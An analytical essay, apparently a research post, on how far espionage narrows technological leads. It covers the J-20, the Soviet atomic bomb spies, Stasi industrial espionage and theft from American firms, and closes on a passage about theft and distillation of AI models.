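Comparing the J-20's development time with the F-22's is a poor way to measure what spying achieved. When the J-20 programme began, China had produced no combat aircraft more advanced than Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. If it then took about as long as the world's most experienced manufacturer, copying may have helped it a great deal. To measure that help, we would need to know how long China would have taken without the stolen files, which can't be determined from the article. Germany caught up mainly through its own steel, chemical and engineering industries, so the German case is evidence for the importance of absorptive capacity rather than a test of espionage.

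Robert Farley questioned whether *Dreadnought* and stealth are comparable. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he pointed out that *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He suggested that a fairer modern parallel would be precision-guided weapons, which also recombine existing technology and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, although the physics behind it dates from the nineteenth century. That defends their claim about stealth well, but it leaves open how many other technologies spread as slowly. By Farley's distinction, a new combination of familiar AI training methods would resemble *Dreadnought*, and a laggard with a good laboratory might copy it quickly.

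Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with the Gillis in the same journal. Horowitz was one of the scholars whose views the article was written to refute. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". This warning applies better to AI than to fighter aircraft, because private companies develop the leading models and run them on chips that others can also buy.

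Events since 2019 have given less support to the Gillis' claim that China would not easily erode American superiority than to the other half of their argument. Bronk describes the current J-20 as technologically mature. China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and about 300 in service by mid-2025, and its factories were reportedly making around 120 a year by the end of 2025. At least two of China's air-to-air missiles outrange their American and European equivalents. Bronk concludes that the traditional Western edge in the air is no longer guaranteed in the Indo-Pacific. *International Security*'s summary of the Gillis' article had made the stronger claim that imitation "no longer saves time or money".

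China has also advanced in engines, the article's strongest example. 19FortyFive, a defence commentary site, dates the J-20's move from Russian to Chinese engines to 2019. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A that appeared to be flying with the more powerful WS-15. But China had been working on engines of this general type since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade. That fits the Gillis' more careful claim that China could catch up, but not quickly or cheaply. Their prediction of lasting American superiority looks much weaker, because a determined laggard can build up its absorptive capacity over time.

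In AI, their argument is strongest when the asset is a difficult manufacturing process, such as chipmaking. It barely applies to stolen weights, because a thief can copy them, however complex they are, without understanding them.

### One theft or a steady leak

After a theft, a leader that progresses faster than the laggard can rebuild its lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is 12 months ahead, measured in months of progress at its own pace. The laggard steals enough to cut the lead to 3 months, then continues at 60% of the leader's pace. The leader pulls away by 0.4 months every month, so it regains the missing 9 months in 9/0.4 = 22.5 months. If the laggard also has a continuing source that supplies 0.4 months' worth of progress every month, the lead stays at 3 months.

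| Time since the theft | Lead with no theft | Lead after one theft | Lead after the theft, with a continuing leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 months | 16.8 | 7.8 | 3 |
| 22.5 months | 21 | 12 | 3 |

After 22.5 months, the laggard is still 9 months better off because of the single theft, but it is no longer close behind. It trails by 12 months, and without the theft it would trail by 21. By then the continuing leak has given it another 9 months of progress, as much as the theft did. The leak also keeps adding to that progress, so repeated access matters more than one large theft over a long race.

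A real leak would probably bring in less as the gap closed, as in Gan's model. If it closed a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, a share of about 13% would hold the lead at 3 months. Halving that share would let the lead settle at 6 months, so a leader can gain a lot from slowing a leak it cannot stop.

A single theft is enough if the race ends within a few months of it, because the leader has no time to pull away again. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead that matters is the one held when the teams choose their precautions, so a theft just before then does the most damage.

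Stolen weights give the laggard a single jump, so it has to steal again for each new model. Distillation also has to be repeated as the leader's models improve. A stolen research method might instead raise the laggard's own pace. If the theft in the example also raised that pace from 60% to 80% of the leader's, the lead would take 45 months to grow back to 12 months. Copying could also lower the laggard's pace if it replaced original research, a possibility economists have studied in East Germany.

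### Why spying rarely lengthens a lead

GAA's point that a leader has little to gain from a laggard's secrets holds even when both sides spy equally hard, because the files the leader steals will mainly cover problems it has already solved, perhaps with worse solutions.

The exception is a leader that is behind in some part of the technology. In 1906 Britain had by far the strongest shipbuilding industry in the world, but the German firm Krupp made better armour. Six inches of Krupp's plate protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a British manufacturer's. If Britain had stolen Krupp's methods, it could have built lighter and faster ships and moved further ahead. The United States might now gain in the same way from the secrets of China's long-range missiles.

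A laggard short of chips has a strong reason to invent methods that save computation. A leader that stole such a method could apply it to many more chips. It would also need less time than most thieves to make the method work, because it already has the researchers and equipment.

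## How much spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb

GAA's main evidence that theft can shorten a lead is the first Soviet atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Most people who have estimated the effect of spying think it brought the Soviet test forward by one to three years. That estimate is uncertain, partly because the Soviet Union also benefited from an official American publication, captured German uranium, and the knowledge that the American bomb had worked.

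### What the spies passed on

In October 1941, before the Manhattan Project was properly under way, Moscow received the MAUD report, a secret British study which found that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that the report came from John Cairncross, a member of the "Cambridge Five" ring of British spies.

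The two most important spies inside the American project were Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team, and Ted Hall. Both reported on the design of the plutonium bomb and on ways of separating uranium isotopes. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also lists Russell McNutt, who supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge; Alan Nunn May, who passed on 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and data about a Canadian reactor; and David Greenglass, who handed over part of a bomb's trigger. The list may be incomplete, since historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times).

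The spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the Soviet department for atomic intelligence after the war, remembered finding about that many in its safes. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes him describing them as mostly classified American reports on reactors, isotope separation plants and the test of the bomb. That many pages could hold detailed engineering as well as ideas.

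### Why the design was so valuable

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up a tiny part of natural uranium, and separating it takes enormous plants, but the bomb can be a simple gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. Reactors make plutonium from ordinary uranium. A gun is too slow for plutonium, which would start to react early and fizzle, so explosives have to squeeze it from all sides at once. This method, called implosion, is much harder to design than a gun.

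In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get uranium, and the Western allies were trying to buy up the world's best ore. GAA explains that the poor ore within Soviet reach was good enough for making plutonium, but that separating uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that if they had produced it earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb.

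A bomb in 1949 had to use plutonium, and Soviet physicists had no samples to study. Fuchs's warning that plutonium fissions spontaneously was new to them. Stealing the implosion design let the Soviet Union get around an American attempt to stop it by controlling a raw material.

### Why two sources were better than one

Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trap. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's history of the Soviet project, one Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted the country to spend huge sums on work with no future. Moscow did nothing with the MAUD report for almost a year, though the German army's advance on the city was also a good reason to delay.

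Beria feared being fed false intelligence, so a second source was valuable. One spy might be deceived or working for the Americans, but getting two spies to deliver the same false design would be much harder. The scientists had their own reasons to want certainty. They told a story that Beria had listed their punishments in case the test failed, and that when it succeeded, he crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labour". Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

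Even with two sources, the scientists had to check everything. In Higgins's newspaper interview *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said the sketches came without all the calculations, so his team had to "repeat all the work done by the Americans". Secrecy slowed the work further. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his colleagues that the material existed, so he presented stolen results in seminars as his own suggestions, and his colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition.

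### How much time the spies saved

Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives the best-known estimate, which is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies. That implies spying saved roughly one and a half to three years. Khariton told Higgins that espionage "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". Georgy Flerov, another leading Soviet physicist, thought it had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

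Estimates for Fuchs alone are slightly lower. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

These figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Holloway interviewed both Khariton and Flerov. His estimate rests on documents and interviews showing how advanced Soviet physics was. In 1941, before the MAUD report reached Moscow, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. This is good evidence that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by themselves, but weaker evidence about when they would have done so. GAA reasonably calls the estimate a subjective guess, though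 one that deserves some deference.

Khariton's testimony is the most persuasive because he used the stolen sketches himself and had a motive to play them down. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced the first bomb. Khariton still credited the spies with saving two or three years.

The Soviet Union's own design work offers a rough check on Holloway's estimate. Khariton's group was already working on a Soviet design when it received the American plans, and it tested a bomb of Soviet design in 1951, at the early end of Holloway's range. Without the American plans, that bomb might have come earlier or later. Copying the American bomb took people away from the Soviet design and probably delayed it, but the lessons of the first bomb must have helped.

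Michael Gordin is the main sceptic. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he considers it an open question whether Soviet scientists saved any time at all, because they checked and rechecked the stolen data so laboriously, but he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". He bases this on evidence about how the project handled its intelligence, and doesn't estimate when the Soviets would have built the bomb without spying. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on the book, he explains that he avoids reasoning about how events might have gone otherwise. Any estimate of time saved requires such reasoning, so his doubt is not an estimate of zero.

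GAA replies that checking a design is easier than inventing one. That seems right, especially since an original design would have needed many of the same calculations. Reducing uncertainty also saves time on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without spies, the Soviet Union had a two-thirds chance of testing a bomb in August 1949 and a one-third chance of following a false lead that delayed the test by three years. The most likely date would be the same with or without spies, but the spies would have saved an average of one year.

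The shortage of plutonium is a better reason for doubt than the checking, because a finished design is no use without plutonium to put in it. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but the schedule slipped, and technical problems forced the project to shut down its first production reactor for a time. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs between its tests of 1949 and 1951. Harold Agnew, an American physicist at Los Alamos, told the National Security Archive that the hard part for the Soviets was building up the industry, and that espionage helped mainly by giving them confidence.

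If plutonium determined the date of the first Soviet test, the stolen design saved time only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished their own after August 1949. But the spies also sent information on reactors, which may have helped produce the plutonium sooner. Most of the testimony is consistent with spying having saved one or two years, and three is possible. For it to have saved no time, Soviet designers would have had to solve implosion unaided, and get it right on the first attempt, by the time the plutonium was ready.

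### What the Soviet Union learned without spies

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, allowed this because he thought the real secrets were technical details, which the report left out. Critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time than the technical details would. The physicist Leo Szilard, whom Schweber and colleagues quote, warned that the report showed every other country the route to a bomb.

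Gordin thinks the critics were more right than Groves. The report showed how large the effort had to be and which methods of separating isotopes might work. It also served as a textbook for thousands of Soviet engineers who could never have seen the stolen files. The spies' material then filled some of the gaps Groves had left, so each source made the other more useful. In the symposium, the historian Barton Bernstein says that nobody yet knows how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb.

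The explosions revealed that a bomb was possible, which Higgins calls the most important secret. They also persuaded Stalin to pay for one. Spies had been reporting on the Western projects since 1941, but the Soviet effort remained small during the war, and Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support. In May 1945 the two men asked for only 400 more people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

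The Soviet programme also got help from Germany. Soviet investigators found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden there, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The nuclear researcher Pavel Oleynikov concluded that the German specialists who worked in the programme were not essential but "certainly accelerated" it, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025).

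These savings can't simply be added together. A year saved on the reactor doesn't produce a bomb any sooner if the design is late, and vice versa. The bombing of Hiroshima probably mattered more than the spies, because without it Stalin might not have paid for the factories needed to build a bomb from a stolen design. Once he had decided to pay, the spies helped his scientists avoid dead ends.

### Did two or three years matter?

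GAA argues that even a small delay to the Soviet bomb might have postponed or prevented the Korean War. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out. Without spies, he might not have had a bomb by then. The war also led to a rapid American build-up. The military budget roughly tripled within a few years, and the number of atomic bombs rose from about 170 in 1949 to about 830 in 1952.

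The dates fit this argument only if spying saved the Soviets about ten months or more. North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, so a test six months later would still have come before the invasion.

Stalin also behaved strangely for someone relying on the bomb as a deterrent. If Khariton was right, Stalin had no bombs in June 1950. He could have been bluffing, but a bluff would work only if other countries thought he had the bomb, and the Soviet government kept its test secret. President Truman announced the test, and Moscow did not officially confirm it until 1951. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's view that this secrecy suggests Stalin did not think the test had made his country secure.

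Stalin had also taken risks without a bomb. He blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He knew from Fuchs that it had too few to seriously threaten the Soviet Union (nine in 1946 and fifty-six in 1948). Other things had changed by 1950. American combat troops had left South Korea, and the communists had won the civil war in China. The Soviet bomb may have contributed to Stalin's decision, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that there would have been no war in 1950 without the spies.

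### Hall's defence of shrinking the lead

Hall believed a long American lead was dangerous. In 1944 he told Soviet intelligence that the USSR should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. When his spying became public in the 1990s, he argued that an unbroken American monopoly might have led to atomic war, perhaps with an attack on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, also thought the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

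Hall feared what a leader might do with its victory. The race models that support GAA's case mostly concern accidents during the race, so a longer lead could reduce the danger of accidents while increasing the one Hall feared.

The Federation of American Scientists replied that the West was not inclined to exploit its monopoly by attacking or starting a preventive war. Truman would not even endorse planning for the bomb's use during the Berlin crisis of 1948. But the American arsenal was small then. Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted until 1951 or 1952, when the United States had hundreds of bombs. Its restraint in 1948 is weaker evidence of how it would have behaved with that larger arsenal.

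Hall's defence also conflicts with GAA's argument about Korea. If the Soviet bomb made the Korean War possible, then Hall helped create the most likely occasion for an atomic attack on China. If the war would have happened anyway, the Soviet bomb may have helped restrain the United States, which makes his defence much stronger.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest parallel is between uranium ore and computer chips. The stolen design let the Soviet Union build a bomb from the materials it could get, and a stolen training method that saves computation could similarly help a lagging rival that is short of chips. GAA concludes that controls on materials and controls on information may reinforce each other. A government that restricts chip exports but lets such methods leak could fail as the United States did with uranium.

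Hiroshima's effect is harder to repeat in AI because companies sell their models and publish test results, so rivals usually learn that something is possible without a spy or a sudden shock. They may still need a spy to learn how it was done.

The Soviet project still needed years of checking and manufacture after it obtained the bomb design, but stolen model weights require neither. The Soviet case may therefore understate how much time a theft of weights could save, and it is a better guide to the theft of training methods.

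The bomb race also had a clear threshold, since one successful Soviet test ended the American monopoly even though the United States still had far more bombs. If AI has no such threshold, a rival that copies one model has only caught up with that model. If it does have one, reaching it a year or two sooner could matter a great deal.

The hydrogen bomb shows the danger of stealing unfinished research. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an account of the early American ideas. The Soviet leadership set up two groups of physicists and showed the material only to the one led by Zeldovich. The American ideas turned out to be misleading, and Sakharov, who was in the other group, found the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. An AI laboratory that stole a rival's research plans could likewise inherit the rival's mistakes.

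## What industrial spying did to productivity gaps and to the firms robbed

The effects of industrial spying are easier to measure than the time spies saved the Soviet bomb project, because economists can compare industries and firms that lost many secrets with others that lost few. Estimates of the time saved rest mostly on the judgement of people who knew the project well. One pair of economists used East Germany's records of what it stole to estimate how far spying narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany. Another pair followed American firms for up to ten years after a theft.

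### East Germany's record of its thefts

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had informants in West German companies and universities. Its foreign intelligence branch logged what they sent in a database, which survived the collapse of the regime only by luck. The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, with each item's arrival date, source and keywords describing its contents. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate what the spying was worth. A working paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) explains the method in detail but gives some different results.

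Glitz and Meyersson measured the gap between the two countries in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have the same number of workers and equally valuable machines, but one produces 20% more, its total factor productivity is 20% higher. Better management can raise this figure as well as better technology.

To link secrets to industries, the researchers took the 2,000 most common keywords, such as "Microcomputer" and "Metallurgy", and assigned as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. This placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. Computers and electronics received 100,279 of them, three times as many as chemicals, the next largest sector.

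They then tested whether a sector's gap with West Germany shrank more in the three years after a large inflow of secrets. The comparison allows for each sector's usual trend, events that affected every sector at once, patenting in both countries and the gap's initial size. In the published version, an increase of one standard deviation in the inflow cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank. The working paper's figure was 6.9.

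### Was it really the spying?

This comparison could understate the benefit of spying, because a burst of West German invention widens the gap and also gives spies more to steal. It could also overstate the benefit if the Stasi spied harder in sectors that were about to catch up anyway.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for what economists call instruments, which here are sources of change in the flow of secrets that had little to do with a sector's prospects. One instrument uses informants who were already active in 1970. Most had technical training and a long-term career at one company, so the Stasi could not easily move them to whichever sector mattered most ten years later. The other uses productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired, lost their jobs or come close to being caught.

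In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated a effect of spying about a third larger than in their basic comparison when they used long-standing informants as the instrument, and about two and a half times as large when they used informants' departures. The departures are the weaker instrument because West Germany might have hunted spies hardest in the sectors where it was about to advance. Neither result differed from the basic estimate by more than chance could explain, so they kept the basic one, which was the smallest.

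They also ran placebo tests. Secrets that East Germany stole should not have helped Denmark or Japan catch up with West Germany, so an apparent effect there would mean the method was picking up something else. They found no sign of such an effect in 18 other developed countries.

### How far the gap narrowed

The published paper estimates that without spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This means spying raised East Germany's relative productivity by about 15%, the figure given in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). In the working paper's data, East German productivity had reached about 35% of the West German level by 1989. By the published estimate, it would have been about 30% without spying.

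The working paper's own estimate is less than half as large, and its wording is confusing. It states that West German productivity was 189% higher than East German productivity in 1989, and that this gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying. But the calculation uses logarithms, and it implies that the *ratio* of West to East German productivity would have been 6.3% higher, at 3.07 instead of 2.89. The gap would then have been about 207%, or 18 points larger. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* puts the increase at 9.5% of the gap, which almost exactly matches the corrected figure.

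| Working paper, 2017 | Gap in 1972 | Gap in 1989 | Gap in 1989 without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 210% | 189% | about 207% |
| Computers and electronics | 376% | 416% | 562% |

Even on this lower estimate, East Germany's overall productivity gap would have barely narrowed between 1972 and 1989 without spying. The gap in electronics widened even though the Stasi concentrated on that sector, but it would have widened much more without the stolen information.

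The race models measure leads in time, and we can roughly convert these results into years. In the working paper's data, productivity in the average East German sector grew by about 4.6% every three years. At that pace, the published estimate equals about nine years of growth and the earlier one about four. East Germany needed almost two decades of continuous spying to gain that much.

### Which secrets helped, and where

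Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have been useless. Starting in 1980, it graded items from 1 ("very valuable") to 5, and it gave only 2.8% of graded items the top grade. In the working paper, a top-grade item had about 70 times the estimated effect of an item in general. Items with the next two grades, which made up the great majority, had no detectable effect. Low-value items, however, also seemed to help a little, so either the grades or the estimates are unreliable in places. Still, the published paper also concludes that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains.

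The number of thefts is a poor measure of the damage. A company that stops 95% of attempted thefts may have protected very little if the other 5% expose its most important methods.

Sectors already close to the West German level of productivity gained the most. The working paper divides its observations into four groups by the size of the gap. The estimated effect is six times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the second largest, and too small to distinguish from zero in the group with the largest. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who were nearly level with their West German counterparts could put stolen information to use.

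This finding makes GAA's argument more worrying. If AI follows the East German pattern, a laggard gains most from theft when it is already close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is when the leader has no margin left.

### Crowding out

Stealing can also weaken a laggard's own research, an effect economists call crowding out. In the working paper, East German sectors that received more secrets applied for fewer patents over the next three years, while West German patenting did not change. At the average inflow of secrets, the estimate implies that East German firms filed roughly a third fewer patents than they would have without spying.

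A fall in patents does not prove an equal fall in research, because engineers who copy a Western computer may work hard and still have nothing to patent. But the Stasi believed that spying had replaced some research, and estimated the saving at about 75 million East German marks.

The harm from crowding out depends on what the missing research would have achieved. Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies in two ways. If its firms had done no extra research to compensate, the productivity gap in 1989 would have been about 0.083 larger on a logarithmic scale. If they had patented more, as the estimates suggest they would have, it would have been 0.061 larger. The extra research would thus have made up about a quarter of the loss from not spying.

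That share could be too low. The simulation assumes that an extra East German patent did little for productivity, based on an estimate not statistically distinguishable from zero. Patents are a crude measure of research, and Glitz and Meyersson used them only because no consistent figures for research spending exist. If research raised productivity more than the patent estimate implies, spying gained East Germany less than the published total.

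Meyersson told the journal *Science* that spying is "a way to keep up", not a strategy for becoming a world leader. OODA Loop reproduces the remarks.

### Why a historian called the same spying a failure

Kristie Macrakis, a historian of science, spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, including the one Glitz and Meyersson used. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping*, she concluded that the spying was mostly futile as a way to surpass the West in science and technology, and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. She wrote that a scientific establishment built on pirated technology "can never be a leader".

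Her main example is the one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, the state firm developing the chip, asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Informants delivered some of these in 1988, and that September the firm presented a chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. Toshiba had already been mass-producing its version for two years, and according to the DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*, each East German chip would have cost about 100 times as much as Toshiba's. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked when mass production would begin, and his embarrassed hosts hurried him away.

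*Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) tells that story and another about an earlier chip, which held a quarter as much data. In 1985 East Germany secretly agreed to pay Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make it. Two years later, the scandal over the machine tools for Soviet submarine propellers frightened Toshiba, which offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence. An East German agent dissolved copies of the chip templates in acid in front of Toshiba's representatives, and East Germany kept the originals.

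The trick achieved little. East German factories struggled to create sterile rooms, and shortages typical of the planned economy delayed production. Each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while a similar chip sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks.

Macrakis and the economists disagree less than they seem to. She said they had "basically quantified" her own findings, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017). She judged the spying by whether East Germany overtook the West, while the economists compared East Germany's performance with how it would have done without the spying. Both views fit electronics, where East Germany lost ground despite the spying but would have lost more without it.

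They differ on whether the money was well spent. The American Economic Association puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the foreign intelligence branch's operating budget in the late 1980s was only about 17.5 million East German and 13.5 million West German marks. On these figures, the returns far exceeded the budget, but the budget leaves out the cost of turning secrets into products. Zatlin reports that East Germany spent 14 billion West German marks on microelectronics, and Macrakis's criticism is strongest against that expense.

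East Germany may also be an unusual case. It had a planned economy and faced a Western trade embargo, as the Barcelona School of Economics points out, and spies now work very differently. The working paper found similar effects in sectors that were more and less open to imports, which suggests that the embargo doesn't explain why spying was so valuable. The influence of planning is harder to rule out. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the Soviet Union, another planned economy, often reached technical dead ends with what it stole. A market economy might have wasted less of what it stole, or might have had less need to steal.

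### What happened to American firms after a theft

In the working paper, East German spying had no detectable effect on West German productivity. American firms seem to have suffered much more. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) collects 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage against firms in the United States from court records, government announcements and news reports. It links 129 of them to China. The thieves delivered the information in 126 of the 164 cases.

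Some of the stolen information was commercial rather than technical. A manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

Kao and Tadepalli compared publicly listed victims with other firms in the same narrow industry. Five years after a successful theft began, the victims' revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than the comparison would predict, and the losses lasted up to ten years. The victims may not have shrunk, because a firm that stood still while its competitors grew would show the same result.

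If thieves merely tended to choose firms that were about to decline, the targets of failed thefts should have declined as well, but they showed no detectable decline. One such target was the paint company Valspar, where police arrested a technical director before he could take its trade secrets to a new employer in Shanghai. Averaged over all the years after the attempt, revenue was about 24% lower where the theft succeeded and 5% lower where it failed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Average research spending was about 16% lower after a successful theft and almost unchanged after a failed one, but chance could explain that difference.

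The harm was also uneven. Revenue fell mainly at firms that claimed large damages, and it fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that theft does more harm where the technology would otherwise have stayed valuable for years. Research spending fell only in industries with many competitors, apparently because the leading firms in concentrated industries still earned enough to pay for it.

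Whole industries seem to have suffered too. Ten years after the first theft linked to China in a sector, American exports in that sector were down 60% relative to closely related products. World exports fell by 10%. Chinese exports dropped at first and later recovered, with no net gain.

### Did the victims become more secretive?

Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that the victims shared less knowledge after such losses, though they had expected it. The firms filed fewer patents, as one would expect when research shrinks, but no fewer per dollar of research. They were no less likely to patent with inventors in China or elsewhere abroad, and other firms cited their patents as often as before.

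The evidence on employment is more ambiguous. Five years after the espionage ended, victim firms employed about 50% fewer Asian scientists and 30% fewer other scientists. The difference between these declines is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could reflect discrimination, or Asian scientists may have had better offers elsewhere. Kao and Tadepalli favour the second explanation because employees' online reviews did not become more negative about inclusion. This evidence is indirect, and they had to infer most of the older ratings from the text of the reviews.

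Patents are also a limited test of secrecy, because a firm patents only knowledge it has decided to publish. After a theft, it could guard its unpatented methods more closely without any change in its patents. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a robbed company usually cuts itself off from foreign researchers.

### Are such large losses plausible?

Kao and Tadepalli could study only thefts that somebody detected and disclosed, and they warn that the typical case may be very different. Prosecutors and companies have more reason to pursue a serious theft than a trivial one, so 40% is probably too high for thefts in general. But the estimate could also be too low if some of the comparison firms had been robbed without knowing it, because their own losses would make the known victims' losses look smaller.

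Comparing robbed firms with firms where the theft failed assumes that the two groups were otherwise similar. But a firm that catches a thief in time may be better run, and a better-run firm would be expected to grow faster. This is hard to rule out with only 38 failed thefts, some at firms without public accounts. The revenue losses still look real, but their size is much less certain.

The fall in exports is harder to believe. Kao and Tadepalli call the effects "surprisingly large" and explain them by noting that victims are often among the largest firms in their industry and that thieves return to the same industries repeatedly. After a decade, the victims' own exports were down by about 70%, and Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that other firms in the same industries gained or lost. For a whole sector's exports to fall by 60%, the victims would have needed to supply roughly 86% of them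 (0.6/0.7). A few robbed firms may dominate some sectors to that degree, but this seems unlikely for most.

The Chinese results are the least reliable. Chinese exports rose in sectors where the theft had failed, which suggests that something other than espionage was affecting them. Kao and Tadepalli accept that their estimates for China may be overstated.

Export figures may also leave out the thief's main gain, because a Chinese firm can use stolen technology to replace imports at home. American exports and world trade would then fall while Chinese exports stayed the same, which is roughly the pattern in the data. The thieves may therefore have gained even though Chinese exports did not rise overall.

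### A faster laggard or a slower leader

GAA's argument assumes that spying shrinks a lead by helping the laggard. The American evidence suggests that theft may also shrink it by holding the leader back. West German industry escaped this, probably because East and West German firms sold in largely separate markets, so West German firms rarely lost customers to East German copies. A company that steals from a direct competitor can also take sales that would have funded the competitor's research.

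Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of a rival progressing at the same pace. If the rival steals three months' worth of knowledge, the lead drops to nine months at once. If the rival instead wins enough of the leader's customers to slow the leader's progress by a fifth, the lead takes 15 months to shrink by the same amount.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a nine-month lead is equally dangerous however it came about. Outside the model, it matters whether theft narrowed the lead by speeding up the laggard or by slowing the leader, because only slowing the leader delays the most advanced system and gives safety researchers longer to prepare for it.

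Theft may slow leading AI companies less than it slows the average American victim. They spend heavily on research, their methods go out of date quickly, and they have few competitors at the frontier. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, revenue fell least in research-heavy industries, and research spending held up in industries dominated by a few firms. If AI follows the same pattern, a theft would shrink the lead mostly by helping the laggard.

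## What has been taken from AI companies and how far it has narrowed the gap

An American jury has convicted one engineer of copying Google's files, and American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on an enormous scale. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights, which would matter most. Whether spying has shrunk the American lead in AI therefore depends mostly on how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories, and on whether it counts as spying.

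### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They covered how to build and run the machines that train AI models, but did not amount to a finished model that a thief could use immediately.

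While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting a copy of Google's system. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning.

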